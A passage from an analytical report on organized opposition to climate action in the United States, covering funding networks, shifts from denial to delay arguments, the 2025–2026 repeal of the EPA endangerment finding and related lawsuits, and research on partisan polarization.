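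### Twelve coalitions

Membership lists show some of what grant records miss. Brulle collected the lists of twelve coalitions that opposed climate action between 1989 and 2015, the best known being the Global Climate Coalition. Drexel University's *Exposing the Networks of Climate Action Opposition, It’s Not Just Oil…* (2019) reports that the coalitions had more than 2,000 member organizations in total. Only 179 belonged to two or more coalitions, and Brulle treats these as the core.

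Electric utilities, coal companies and railroads were the most numerous members. The core included Peabody Energy, the railroad Norfolk Southern, the Southern Company and the Edison Electric Institute. Roberts, in *Brown Climate and Development Lab brings new wave of climate change countermovement*, divides the core into three communities: coal, rail and utilities; the oil companies, working mainly through the American Petroleum Institute; and the conservative movement. In a later network analysis, Hall, Loy and Brulle also found three communities but grouped manufacturers with coal and utilities.

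The coalitions grew when Congress or a treaty threatened to limit emissions. They were most active around the Kyoto talks in 1997, during the debates over John McCain and Joseph Lieberman's climate bills in 2003 and 2004, and before the 2008 election. After Republicans won the House in 2010, many of them disbanded because the threat had passed. Think tanks stayed active between these periods. The yearly contributions they received more than doubled between 2003 and 2018, and the foundations that funded them gave steadily throughout.

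A membership list can't show how involved each member was. A company that paid its dues and never came to a meeting counts the same as one that wrote the press releases. The choice to study coalitions also affects which groups look important. Conservative groups were peripheral in this network, but the coalitions were largely a way for companies to pool resources. A sample of conferences or books would have put the think tanks nearer the center.

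The industry groups also had far more money than the grant studies suggest. Roberts reports that the American Petroleum Institute alone spent more than $50 million a year on public relations over the decade before 2019. That is more than Brulle and colleagues' estimate for the climate work of all 128 nonprofits, although much of the institute's spending presumably promoted oil and gas in general. The grant studies leave out lobbying too. *Supply chain linkages and the extended carbon coalition* attributes 66 percent of all US lobbying on climate policy to companies, associations and other groups that had publicly opposed cutting emissions. Many of them bought from or sold to large emitters but were not large emitters themselves.

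### Who was at the center

*Network structure and influence of the climate change counter-movement* (Farrell 2015, printed in *Nature Climate Change* in 2016) maps 4,556 individuals and their ties to 164 organizations that promoted contrarian views. Some of the individuals sat on boards and others had looser ties. Farrell linked two organizations whenever the same person was connected to both.

He then measured each organization's betweenness centrality, which is a way of finding go-betweens. Suppose a think tank and a trade association have nobody in common, but each shares a board member with the same foundation. The shortest route between them runs through the foundation, so news and introductions are likely to pass through it. For any organization, the score is a sum over every pair of the others:

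centrality = sum of (shortest routes through the organization ÷ all shortest routes between the pair)

An organization scores high if it lies on many such routes and near zero if it is at the edge of the network, regardless of its size or wealth.

Farrell used IRS data to record whether each organization had received money from ExxonMobil or the Koch family foundations between 1993 and 2013. Those that had were significantly more central in the network. Neither the amount they received nor their total assets made a detectable difference. Farrell concludes that having a tie to these donors mattered more than the amount given, because the tie signified that an organization had entered a smaller circle of influence.

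The same data also fit the opposite explanation, that companies seeking influence fund groups that are already well connected. Farrell's measure of funding is a single yes or no for two decades, so it can't show whether the money or the connections came first. Brulle suspects that something like Farrell's account is true of the conservative foundations, whose grants he thinks other wealthy donors use as a guide, but he calls this conjecture. The centrality result does establish that ExxonMobil's small share of the traceable money is a poor measure of its place in the network.

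Farrell also compared the organizations' texts with articles from the *New York Times*, the *Washington Times* and *USA Today*. He used cosine similarity, which runs from 0 for texts with nothing in common to 1 for a perfect match. Groups with ExxonMobil or Koch money wrote texts that were closer to the newspapers' coverage, even after he controlled for the groups' type, age and assets. In his fullest model, though, corporate ties had a smaller effect (3.29) than being a think tank (4.28) or an advocacy group (8.04). Similarity is weak evidence of influence, because Farrell compared texts from the same year. A think tank that responded to every climate story in the *New York Times* would score well even if it had no effect on the paper's coverage.

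### How environmental groups compare

Critics have long said that environmental groups had more money, and they are right about total income. The Capital Research Center puts environmental groups' 2010 income at $3.7 billion, against $1.5 billion for the groups on Brulle's list. But the environmental total includes money for land, trails and wildlife, so using it to compare climate spending repeats the *Guardian*'s mistake.

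Brulle had made that objection himself in 2011, when the communication scholar Matthew Nisbet published a similar comparison. Brulle told the *New York Times* that the Nature Conservancy accounted for about a fifth of environmental groups' spending and "basically buys land for conservation". He also had his name removed as a reviewer of Nisbet's report. The Capital Research Center calls this a double standard. It has a point about the 2014 study, in which Brulle gave his opponents' total income without trying to separate out their climate work, though he did try in 2021.

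Nisbet's report is still the more useful comparison because he also estimated spending on climate and energy alone:

| In 2009 | Environmental groups | Opponents, including industry associations |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $1.7 billion | $907 million |
| Spending on all programs | $1.4 billion | $787 million |
| Spending on climate and energy | $394 million | $259 million |

On climate and energy, the environmental groups outspent their opponents by about three to two. The opponents' $259 million is far above the $36 million in the 2021 study. This seems to be largely because Nisbet counted industry associations. Neither total includes individual companies' spending on lobbying, where opponents of emission cuts had the advantage. The Capital Research Center adds that the federal government spent more than $166 billion on climate change between 1993 and 2014, but that covers government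 programs of every kind, so it isn't comparable with an advocacy campaign's budget.

The two sides' donors also gave in different ways. Nisbet (2018) found that the large climate foundations treated warming mainly as a pollution problem, to be solved by pricing carbon and shifting to renewable energy, and favored "insider" groups that negotiated for policy. Brulle and colleagues report that progressive foundations paid for single projects and short-term efforts, while conservative ones supported the same institutions year after year and let them choose their subjects. A think tank with that kind of support could publish on climate when a bill came up and on taxes at other times.

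## From denial to delay, and into government, 2007 to 2026

By 2007 an American company could no longer flatly deny global warming without losing influence in Washington, including over the details of any climate law. That February the IPCC called the warming "unequivocal". In April the Supreme Court ruled in *Massachusetts v. EPA* that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Clean Air Act, so the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had the power to limit them. Democrats had just taken control of Congress and were drafting emissions limits, and BP, General Electric and Duke Energy had joined environmental groups in asking for a law. Conservative think tanks were under less pressure to concede, because foundations kept funding them, but they changed their arguments too.

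### Half a million claims

Coan, Boussalis and colleagues (2021), in *Computer-assisted classification of contrarian claims about climate change*, trained a computer program to find contrarian claims and sort them into five families:

1. Global warming is not happening.
2. Humans are not causing it.
3. Its effects will not be bad.
4. Policies and technologies to limit it will not work, or will do harm.
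5. Climate science, or the people who promote it, cannot be trusted.

They applied the program to 255,449 documents that 20 conservative think tanks and 33 blogs published between 1998 and 2020. About 515,000 of the roughly 4.6 million paragraphs contained a claim.

A program of this kind learns from paragraphs that people have labeled. The researchers first tried 60 undergraduates, who agreed only slightly more often than chance. They then recruited 30 volunteers from Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts contrarian claims. At least three volunteers labeled each paragraph without knowing who had written it, and the researchers kept the most common label. On practice paragraphs with known answers, the volunteers recognized claims from the first four families at least 95 percent of the time and from the fifth 86 percent. But they were right about only half of the paragraphs that contained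 no contrarian claim. People who spend their free time rebutting such claims may be too quick to see them, and a vote among three does little to correct such a frequent error. The researchers therefore corrected clear labeling errors in 2,904 paragraphs themselves for the final test.

They scored the program on precision, the share of its labels that were right, and recall, the share of the real claims that it found. The F1 score combines the two:

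F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The program averaged 0.79 across all the categories, where a perfect score is 1, with a precision of 0.83 and a recall of 0.75. It was weakest on the fourth family, claims about policy, with a precision of 0.86 and a recall of 0.64. For every 100 real policy claims, it would find 64 and wrongly add about 10 others, for a total of 74. The same calculation for the fifth family gives 91. The program therefore probably understates how much of the material was about policy.

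Even so, policy claims came to dominate the think tanks' output. Around 2000 they gave roughly equal space to the fourth and fifth families, but after 2008 they consistently gave more to policy claims. In the second quarter of 2009, when the House of Representatives was debating a bill to cap emissions, more than 40 percent of the think tanks' claims were about the harm climate policies would do. Such claims tended to increase when a member of Congress introduced a bill and again before a vote.

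The fifth family also changed from 2005, as the think tanks moved from criticizing models and data to accusing scientists, activists and politicians of alarmism, hypocrisy and corruption. These accusations peaked in late 2009, after somebody stole emails from climate scientists at the University of East Anglia in England and posted them online. Contrarians called the affair "Climategate" and read the emails as proof of fraud, but several official inquiries found no fraud. Blogs had attacked science and scientists more than anything else from the start, and they denied the warming itself more often than the think tanks did.

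"From denial to delay" is a fair summary of these trends, but it exaggerates the break. McCright and Dunlap found that think tanks were already warning about the cost of climate policy in the 1990s, and challenges to models, data and the consensus still made up about a tenth of the think tanks' claims at the end of the period. The timing also suggests that the think tanks were responding to bills in Congress rather than conceding the science. Coan and colleagues also found that think tanks that got a larger share of their money from ten central conservative donors made relatively more attacks on science and scientists and fewer on policy. That result covers only 14 think tanks and can't show whether the donors shaped the message or chose groups that already held it.

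Accusations against people have remained common on social media. Skeptical Science reports that when a later version of the program was run on five million climate tweets from 2022, more than half of the contrarian claims contained attacks on scientists, activists and other climate actors.

### Discourses of delay

Somebody can accept everything in an IPCC report and still argue against doing much about it. Lamb, Mattioli and colleagues (2020), in *Discourses of climate delay*, define such arguments as ones that accept climate change but justify inaction or inadequate efforts. They drew up a first list from their own experience as social scientists, then refined it with testimony to the Massachusetts legislature and news from four countries. The result was 12 discourses of four types:

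| Type | Discourses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Redirect responsibility | Individualism; "whataboutism"; the free-rider excuse | The British politician Nigel Farage objected to closing smelters because Britain produces 1.8 percent of the world's carbon dioxide |
| Push non-transformative solutions | Technological optimism; fossil fuel solutionism; all talk, little action; no sticks, just carrots | The British minister Matt Hancock said he had heard that electric planes were "on the horizon" |
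| Emphasize the downsides | Appeals to social justice; appeals to well-being; policy perfectionism | A Massachusetts Petroleum Council official warned of starvation if fossil fuel use ended tomorrow |
| Surrender | Change is impossible; doomism | A *New Yorker* opinion article urged readers to admit that they could not prevent a climate apocalypse |

Many of these are ordinary policy arguments, and some are good ones. Lamb and colleagues list a German minister's defense of a low carbon price as policy perfectionism. The minister argued that the government was also responsible for social peace, and that worry has a basis, since France dropped a planned fuel tax rise in December 2018 after weeks of violent protests. A poor country's demand that rich ones cut emissions first could count as whataboutism, although the UN climate treaty says developed countries should take the lead. Whether a sentence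 is an excuse or a reasonable condition can depend on who says it, and readers can't judge that from a list of sentences. People can also use such a list to dismiss critics without answering them.

Lamb and colleagues accept part of this. They write that the discourses often contain partial truths and that people may offer them in good faith. They reserve the charge of delay for arguments that "misrepresent rather than clarify". This rule is sensible but requires a judgment about each argument and speaker, which the typology doesn't supply. They also did not measure how often people use these arguments or whether the arguments change policy. Supporters of climate action can cause delay as well. Stern (2020), in *Well-meaning discourses of climate delay*, gives the example of activists who insist on transforming the whole economy and reject smaller steps.

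Most delay arguments concern costs, fairness and forecasts more than established findings, so they are not manufactured doubt. They can still be dishonest if the people making them privately believe something else, but proving that requires internal documents.

### The 2024 congressional report

In 2021 the House Oversight Committee, then under Democratic control, subpoenaed ExxonMobil, Chevron, BP, Shell, the American Petroleum Institute and the US Chamber of Commerce. Democratic staff of that committee and of the Senate Budget Committee published their final report, *Denial, Disinformation, and Doublespeak*, in April 2024. They concluded that the companies had moved from denying the science to professing support for climate goals while working against them, often through trade associations. They also concluded that all six organizations had obstructed the investigation.

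The House committee had released some of the most damaging papers in 2022. ExxonMobil publicly supported the Paris Agreement, but in a 2019 memo prepared for its chief executive, staff advised removing a reference to the agreement from an industry statement because it could commit the company to advocating the agreement's goals. A widely quoted Shell email is weaker evidence. An employee wrote that the company's published scenario for reaching net-zero emissions had nothing to do with its business plans, but Shell had said much the same in its scenarios' disclaimers.

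ExxonMobil replied that the allegations were old, that it had already answered them in hearings and in court, and that climate change was real. The Petroleum Institute dismissed the report as election-year politics. The charge of partisanship is partly fair, since one party's staff chose the documents and wrote the conclusions, but it doesn't explain the memo on Paris. The report's strongest evidence concerns the gap between what companies promised and what they intended. It adds less to the evidence that they misrepresented climate science, most of which still comes from the older Exxon and Global Climate Coalition papers.

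In May 2024, the committees' Democratic leaders asked the Justice Department to investigate. Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025, and the department soon took the companies' side.

### Five authors at the Energy Department

Trump's energy secretary, Chris Wright, had run a company that provides fracking services to oil and gas producers. In 2025 he chose five authors to review climate science. They were John Christy and Roy Spencer, who maintain a satellite temperature record; the climatologist Judith Curry; the physicist Steven Koonin, a former chief scientist at BP and an Energy Department official under Barack Obama; and the economist Ross McKitrick. All five had criticized mainstream climate science or its use in policy for years. That April the administration had dismissed the several hundred people preparing the next National Climate Assessment, the government's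 regular review of the subject.

The department published the five authors' report on July 29, 2025. They accepted that carbon dioxide warms the planet but argued that climate models exaggerate the warming, that extra carbon dioxide helps plants grow, that the economic damage will be smaller than commonly believed, and that American policy would have an undetectably small direct effect on the global climate. They named themselves and their sponsor, and they had held these views long before Wright hired them, so the report does not fit the strict definition of manufactured doubt. But it resembles the 1998 communications plan, which aimed to set up an alternative to the IPCC with a few well-chosen scientists.

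Within five weeks, more than 85 climate scientists, organized by Andrew Dessler and Robert Kopp, had published a rebuttal of over 400 pages. They accused the five authors of using evidence selectively and misreading studies. On sea level, for example, the five had written that American tide gauges showed no obvious acceleration, although satellites show that the global rate of rise has roughly doubled since 1993. Zeke Hausfather, who had found that past climate models predicted warming well, said the five had ignored that result and used one figure from his paper's supplement to cast doubt on models. Benjamin Santer, the target of the 1996 attack on the IPCC, said they had misrepresented his work too. Some of the five authors' points were sound. Mainstream researchers had already said that some recent models run too hot and that the highest emissions scenario had become implausible.

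The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the government on science, paid for a separate review from their own funds. Their committee assessed whether the evidence since 2009 still supported the EPA's finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, rather than going through the Energy Department's report line by line. In September 2025 it concluded that the finding was accurate and that the evidence for it had become stronger. The Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee had already opened an investigation into the review.

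The way Wright formed the group led to a lawsuit. A 1972 law requires federal advisory committees to have balanced membership, meet in public and release their records. The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued in August 2025, saying the department had met none of these requirements. Wright dissolved the group in September, but the case continued, and in January 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts ruled that the department had broken the law. The ruling addressed the group's secrecy and balance but not its scientific claims.

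### The repeal of the endangerment finding

On the day the Energy Department released the report, the EPA used it in a proposal to repeal the endangerment finding. The Clean Air Act requires the agency to limit any pollutant from new vehicles that it judges likely to endanger public health or welfare. In 2009 the EPA made that judgment about six greenhouse gases. The finding obliged the agency to regulate them, though it set no limits itself. Nearly all federal climate rules under the act were based on it, according to AP's *Public health, green groups sue EPA over repeal of rule* (2026).

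The EPA completed the repeal on February 12, 2026, abolishing all greenhouse gas standards for cars and trucks along with the finding. By then the agency said it was no longer relying on the Energy Department's report, and it argued mainly from the law. Brasher and Malone (2026), in *The Future of Climate Change Regulation and Litigation After EPA’s Repeal*, summarize the agency's position that the relevant section of the act covers regional air pollution, not global, and that the link between vehicle emissions and public health is too indirect. The agency also argued that cutting emissions from American vehicles would be futile because it would barely affect the climate, which is similar to what Lamb and colleagues call whataboutism. The largest American retreat on climate policy therefore does not officially depend on any claim that the scientists are wrong, most likely because the agency's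 lawyers expected to lose an argument about evidence.

They may lose the argument about the law too. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Will Courts Uphold the EPA's Rescission of the "Endangerment Finding"?* (2026), a legal scholar calls the EPA's case "wholly unpersuasive," though he once drafted a brief for the Cato Institute that read the act the same way. He writes that the Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Massachusetts v. EPA* in 2007 and rarely reverses its own interpretation of a statute. But the Court is much more conservative now, and the EPA is relying on the Court's more recent rulings against broad regulatory power.

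Seventeen health and environmental groups sued over the repeal on February 18 in the federal appeals court in Washington. A month later, 24 states and other governments joined a second suit, according to Mondaq's *Challenges To EPA's Repeal Of The 2009 Endangerment Finding*. The repeal remains in force. On October 5, 2026, the court refused a request by a group of young people to suspend it during the litigation. The judges said only that the request did not meet the strict standard for a suspension, according to *Venner v. EPA*, a page by Our Children's Trust, which represents the group. The court has yet to set a schedule for arguments on the repeal itself. The EPA has also repealed carbon limits for power plants that burn fossil fuels. A coalition led by New York challenged that decision on October 1, according to Setty (2026) in *Blue States Fight EPA Rollback Of Power Plant Climate Rules*.

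### The deception lawsuits

Nearly 60 state and local governments have also sued energy companies since 2017, according to National Law Review's *Future of Climate Liability Litigation Up in the Air in Suncor*. Many rely on the internal documents from Exxon and its rivals. The governments argue that the companies knew the harm their products would cause, misled the public about it, sold more fuel as a result, and should help pay for the damage.

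The plaintiffs have to prove each of those steps, and the links between them are harder to prove than what the companies knew. A court would need to decide how much less fuel people would have burned if the companies had been honest, and how much of a particular flood or fire resulted from the difference. No jury has yet reached these questions in a government's suit for climate damages. In the closest precedent, a New York judge ruled in 2019, after a trial, that ExxonMobil had not misled investors about how it accounted for future climate regulation. That case was about financial disclosures, not what the company had told the public about the science.

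The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued ExxonMobil and Suncor Energy in 2018. The companies deny wrongdoing, but so far the parties have fought mostly over whether a state court may hear the case. The companies contend that Boulder is trying to use damages to regulate worldwide emissions, which they say only the federal government can do. The Colorado Supreme Court disagreed in May 2025. Justice Richard Gabriel wrote that a lawsuit does not become regulation "merely because it might have an impact" on how companies behave, according to Colorado Politics' *U.S. Supreme Court to hear bid by oil companies* (2026). A dissenting justice predicted "regulatory chaos" if every local government could sue. Hawaii's highest court has allowed a similar suit by Honolulu, but Maryland's dismissed three this year. In the Maryland ruling, Justice Brynja Booth wrote that "no amount of creative pleading"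 could hide an attempt to regulate global conduct, according to National Law Review's *Suncor v. Boulder Brings Future of State Climate Litigation Before Supreme Court*.

The US Supreme Court heard the companies' appeal on October 5, 2026, the same day the appeals court left the endangerment repeal in force. Aspen Public Radio's *Supreme Court hears Boulder climate case* (2026) describes conservative justices as receptive to the companies. Even liberal justices asked whether making companies pay for deceptive marketing would have the same effect as ordering them to cut emissions. But several justices doubted that the Court could take the case before a trial, and the Court could send it back to Colorado on that ground alone. Justice Samuel Alito has recused himself, and CBS News' *Supreme Court wrestles with energy companies' bid to block major climate-change lawsuit* explains that a 4–4 tie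 would leave the Colorado ruling in place.

The Trump administration supports the companies, but its position is awkward. In 2011 the Supreme Court threw out a climate suit brought under federal common law against power companies, because Congress had given the EPA the job of regulating their emissions. The administration now tells the Court that federal law bars Boulder's suit, while the EPA says the Clean Air Act gives it no authority to limit vehicle emissions to protect the global climate. Mondaq's *Climate Change and State Authority* notes that some commentators think the repeal weakens the companies' defense. The companies would still have a defense, because they also argue that the Constitution itself bars states from applying their laws to pollution from elsewhere and from interfering in foreign policy.

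A broad ruling for the companies could end Boulder's suit and most of the others, and courts in New Jersey and Washington State have paused climate cases until the Supreme Court decides. KSUT's *SCOTUS hears arguments on whether Colorado or federal court should hear Boulder* (2026) reports that no decision is expected before spring 2027. If Boulder wins, the case returns to Colorado, where the companies' other federal defenses are still pending and no court has yet ruled on whether they deceived the public.

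## Did the campaigns widen the partisan gap?

Social scientists have spent about two decades studying whether organized doubt helped divide Republicans and Democrats over climate change. The division itself is not in dispute. In 2000, Democrats were 14 percentage points more likely than Republicans to tell Gallup that they worried a great deal about climate change. By 2017 the gap was 49 points, according to The Breakthrough Institute's *How Liberal Elites Have Cued Climate Polarization*.

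A campaign can mislead a whole country without widening that gap. If it lowers acceptance of the science from 80 to 70 percent among Democrats and from 60 to 50 percent among Republicans, the gap is 20 points both before and after. To widen it, the campaign has to move the parties by different amounts:

effect on the gap = (Republican share without the campaigns − Republican share with them) − (Democratic share without the campaigns − Democratic share with them)

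Polls can measure the partisan gap on climate change as it is, but not what it would have been if nobody had paid for climate doubt.

Comparing years of heavy and light campaigning doesn't isolate the campaigns' effect, because too much else changed at once. When a climate bill came before Congress, think tanks published more, politicians talked more about climate and newspapers ran more stories, all within a few months. Dunlap and Brulle (2020), in *Sources and Amplifiers of Climate Change Denial*, treat doubt as one strategy among several, alongside corporate lobbying and industry's political action committees. The parties were also moving apart on most other subjects, and Antonio and Brulle (2011), in *The Unbearable Lightness of Politics*, describe the split over warming as closely tied to that broader polarization.

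*A Cooling Climate for Change* (2013), by the political scientist Deborah Guber, compares Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010 and finds similar party patterns on other environmental problems. Conservative think tanks disputed many of those problems too, so her result doesn't rule out their influence. But it suggests that part of the gap on climate would have opened even if nobody had singled out climate science. A growing gap could also have made the campaigns more effective, even if the campaigns helped widen it. *Understanding the Political and Psychological Roots of Climate Misinformation* (2025) describes misinformation as flourishing where people are already polarized and see most things through politics.

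### Ten years of Gallup polls

The standard evidence on how the gap grew comes from McCright and Dunlap (2011), in *The Politicization of Climate Change and Polarization in the American Public's Views*. They used ten Gallup polls, one each March from 2001 to 2010, with 1,000 to 1,060 American adults in each. One question asked whether the effects of global warming had already begun:

| Share saying the effects had begun | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
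|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 60.4% | 49.1% | 11.3 |
| 2005 | 63.5% | 41.4% | 22.1 |
| 2008 | 75.6% | 42.2% | 33.4 |
| 2010 | 69.7% | 29.0% | 40.7 |

Each poll reached only a few hundred supporters of each party, so any single figure could be off by about five points, but the trend is much too large to be sampling error.

McCright and Dunlap then checked whether the growing gap could be a by-product of other differences between the parties' supporters. They used logistic regression, which models the odds that a person gives a certain answer, and held constant ideology, education, age, sex, race, income, church attendance and sympathy with the environmental movement. They placed people on a five-point scale from Republican to Democrat. In their results, each step toward the Democratic end raised the logarithm of the odds of saying that warming had begun by

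0.214 + 0.037 × (year − 5.48)

where 2001 is year 1, 2010 is year 10 and 5.48 is the average. Republicans and Democrats are four steps apart, so being a Democrat instead of an otherwise similar Republican multiplied the odds by about 1.2 in 2001 and 4.6 in 2010. On whether humans were the main cause, the same calculation gives about 1.6 and 3. The parties therefore separated more slowly on human responsibility, although that was the point the Global Climate Coalition had fought hardest over in the 1990s.

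The gap grew in three stages. Until 2005 it grew mostly because Republicans became less convinced, and from 2005 to 2008 entirely because Democrats became more convinced. From 2008 to 2010 the share who were convinced fell in both parties, but more than twice as far among Republicans. Organized doubt could have widened the gap even when Republicans weren't becoming less convinced. The scientific evidence was getting stronger throughout the decade, and without the campaigns Republicans might have become more convinced along with Democrats.

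Some of the Republican decline may also come from people who left the party without changing their minds about the climate. McCright and Dunlap cite research showing that American voters were sorting themselves between the parties in this way on many issues, following politicians and activists who had done so earlier.

The partisan gap was wider among more educated people. On whether warming had begun, the parties were 19 points apart among people without a college degree and 34 points apart among graduates, averaged over the ten polls. The gap was 42 points among people who said they understood global warming very well, and 18 among everyone else. A simple lack of information can't explain this pattern, and more information of the usual kind would probably not remove it. McCright and Dunlap attribute it to elite cues, the signals that politicians and other prominent figures give about what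 their side believes. People who follow the news closely pick up more of these signals, and on a technical subject they have little else on which to base their opinions.

The campaigns could still have contributed under this explanation, since contrarian scientists and think tanks supplied one side's cues. But the polls do not record whether respondents had seen an advertisement or heard a contrarian on the radio. The timing also fits poorly with direct persuasion, because Republicans and Democrats differed little in their beliefs about global warming before the Kyoto debate of 1997, even though the coalition and its allies had been at work for eight years.

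### Corporate money and conservative voters

Farrell (2015), in *Corporate funding and ideological polarization about climate change*, analyzed 40,785 texts on climate change, containing more than 39 million words, that the 164 organizations in his network study produced between 1993 and 2013. According to DeSmog, a website that tracks climate denial, 84 of the organizations had taken money from ExxonMobil or the Koch family foundations. Farrell could compare them with the other 80, which makes the design stronger than a study of funded groups alone. He used a computer to sort the texts by theme and compared how often each theme appeared in the two sets over time. The groups with corporate money were more likely to produce texts meant to polarize the issue, and their themes diverged from those of the other groups. For example, they wrote more about natural climate cycles and the benefits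 of carbon dioxide.

Farrell concludes that corporate funding influenced what the groups wrote, though here too the companies may have picked groups that already held these views. A more basic limit in explaining the partisan gap is that the texts show only what the groups wrote, and a position paper can't directly change the minds of voters who don't read it.

Other countries are the closest substitute for an America without the campaigns. In 2018 the psychologist Matthew Hornsey and two colleagues published surveys from 25 countries that measured how closely climate skepticism was linked to conservatism and to belief in conspiracy theories. The links were stronger and more consistent in the United States than in any of the other 24 countries, and in most of those they were weak. Conservatives in general therefore have no fixed tendency to reject climate science, and something about American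 politics must account for much of the American gap.

The countermovement is an obvious possible explanation for the wide partisan gap in the United States, since most of its organizations were American. *The ideological divide and climate change opinion*, a 2014 review, cites a comparison of climate coverage in 2001 and 2007 in which American newspapers used twice as many hedging words as Spanish ones. But the United States also differs in having two parties that take opposing sides on nearly every issue, a large fossil fuel industry whose workers vote, and a tradition of suspicion toward federal power. A comparison of 25 countries can't separate the effects of these factors, because countries with strong fossil fuel industries tend to have both the lobbyists and the voters who stand to lose from climate policy.

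### The case for party cues

The political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula accept that the partisan gap is real and that campaigns of doubt existed, but they dispute that the campaigns reached enough people to cause the gap. They argue that voters follow their own party's leaders and react against the other party's, and that news coverage of climate change gave Republicans far more opportunity to react against Democratic leaders.

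In a 2018 study, summarized in their Breakthrough Institute essay, Merkley and Stecula measured who appeared in American news about climate change between 1984 and 2014, including in the *Wall Street Journal* and on Fox News. Deniers of the science never appeared in more than 25 percent of the articles. Industry groups appeared more often over time, but only 16 percent of their messages denied the science, and most of those denials came around the Kyoto debate. The share of coverage that stressed scientific uncertainty fell from nearly 45 percent in 1997 to about 10 percent in 2014. Of the articles the researchers read individually, only 8 percent gave contrarians equal standing or openly rejected the science.

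Their comparison with other scientific controversies strengthens the case. A contrarian expert contested the mainstream view in 17 percent of climate articles that featured an expert, compared with about 40 percent for nuclear power and genetically modified food. If conflicting experts were enough to split the parties, those two subjects should have split them more than climate did.

In the same coverage, politicians appeared in about a quarter of climate stories around the time of Kyoto and in more than half by 2014. Democrats were at times in more than half of the stories, and 90 to 100 percent of their messages since the 1990s had supported climate science or climate policy. Republicans had appeared less often since 2001, recently in under 10 percent of the coverage, and their messages were mixed. During George W. Bush's presidency, fewer than one in five of those messages cast doubt on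 the science. In Barack Obama's second term, more than 40 percent rejected the science or policies to limit warming.

Al Gore is Merkley and Stecula's main example. In 2007, the year after his documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* came out, he appeared in nearly a quarter of network television stories on climate change and more than half of those on Fox, and three out of four Republicans already disliked him.

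Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, tested whether party cues changed opinion. They combined nearly 200 polls into quarterly (2001–2014) and yearly (1986–2014) measures of climate skepticism, then compared these with the messages in the news. Messages from Democrats were associated with later skepticism among Republicans. In a survey experiment with 3,000 Americans, Republicans who saw Democratic politicians endorse climate science also reported more skeptical views.

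The news counts are good evidence that contrarians did not flood the mainstream press after 2000. They are weaker evidence for 1996 and 1997, when newspapers quoted the leading contrarians about as often as eminent climate scientists. A ceiling of 25 percent is also high for a position with so little scientific support. The counts mostly exclude talk radio and blogs, where contrarian claims were common. Merkley and Stecula themselves say that Fox was far more likely than other outlets to carry messages disputing the scientific consensus, though it did not often quote established skeptics.

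The dates fit the Gore example poorly. In the Gallup polls, the share of Republicans who said warming had begun was 44.9 percent in March 2006, shortly before the documentary opened, and 46.4 percent a year later. It was still 42.2 percent in March 2008. The steep fall came over the next two years, when Obama won the presidency and Democrats tried to pass a bill capping emissions. A backlash against Democrats could explain that fall, but so could conservative think tanks' claims about the harm of climate policy, which peaked during the same debate, or the recession that began in December 2007. These explanations are also hard to separate in the polls that Merkley and Stecula used, because Democrats were in the news most when climate legislation was moving, which was also when the countermovement worked hardest.

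George Marshall, a specialist in climate communication, raises a different objection in his reply in The Breakthrough Institute's *Debate*. He argues that counting appearances understates deniers' influence, because a confident performer with a good story will persuade people better than a nervous scientist full of caveats. He may be right about individual television debates. But by 2014 most of the coverage did not pit a denier against a scientist, and even a persuasive denier has to be invited to appear before he can sway an audience.

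Data on Covid vaccines offer some support for Merkley and Stecula. Oreskes and Conway (2022) report that among Americans who said in spring 2021 that they would definitely refuse the vaccine, 67 percent were Republicans and 12 percent Democrats. The gap grew later that year even as evidence of the vaccines' safety accumulated. No industry had spent twenty years preparing the public to distrust these particular vaccines. Oreskes and Conway, who also wrote *Merchants of Doubt*, trace the rejection of science to prior political beliefs, so they and their critics disagree less than the titles of their works suggest.

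### Working through politicians

If a campaign persuades a party's politicians, and the politicians then persuade its voters, researchers studying party cues will attribute the whole effect to the politicians. Merkley and Stecula concede in their essay that organized denial "may well have had an important influence" on Republican officeholders. Party cues could therefore be how the campaigns influenced voters, rather than an alternative explanation for the partisan gap.

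The second half of this chain, from politicians to the public, has fairly good support. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, compared two subjects on which conservatives often reject a scientific consensus. Following the news was perhaps the strongest predictor of conservatives' skepticism about climate change but had no influence on their views of evolution. People apparently get their views of evolution from church or family and their views of climate change from politics. The United States was also the only country in his data where political interest was associated with more doubt among conservatives and more belief among liberals. In a survey experiment, Tesler found evidence that Americans would be less skeptical of human-caused warming if more Republicans in Congress accepted it, but this was not true of evolution.

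Many documents record the campaigns' efforts to influence politicians, but there is no good measurement of their effect. The coalition met weekly with members of Congress before the 1997 Senate vote, and Republican committee chairmen invited contrarians to testify. In 2008, Americans for Prosperity, a group that Charles and David Koch helped found, began asking candidates to pledge to oppose any climate legislation that raised government revenue. Most of the new House Republicans elected in 2010 had signed the pledge. McCright and Dunlap describe climate skepticism as a litmus test for Republican candidates that year. Bob Inglis, a South Carolina congressman who supported a carbon tax, lost his primary in a landslide.

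These events fit the claim that organized pressure moved the party. In 2008 the Republican presidential nominee, John McCain, campaigned for a cap on emissions, and two years later few Republican candidates would have dared to. Yet the pledge was about taxes and did not require signers to doubt any scientific finding. Inglis had also angered his voters on other issues, including the bank bailout. Republican politicians had their own reasons to oppose an expensive Democratic bill, and many represented districts that produced coal or oil. They might have taken the same position and raised the same scientific doubts without outside money.

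If the campaigns captured Republican politicians in the 1990s, it is hard to explain why so few of the party's messages disputed the science under Bush. Perhaps the think tanks had prepared arguments that politicians didn't need until a climate law seemed likely to pass. The campaigns would then have been necessary for what happened after 2008, but not sufficient to cause it. Nobody has shown this, and it would be very hard to show because researchers can't compare the Republican Party with a similar party that the campaigns didn't reach.

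### What happens when people see a doubtful message

Experiments can measure the effect of a single message, though they can't recreate the conditions of the 1990s. Researchers randomly assign people to see the message or not, so any later difference between the two groups must come from the message or from chance.

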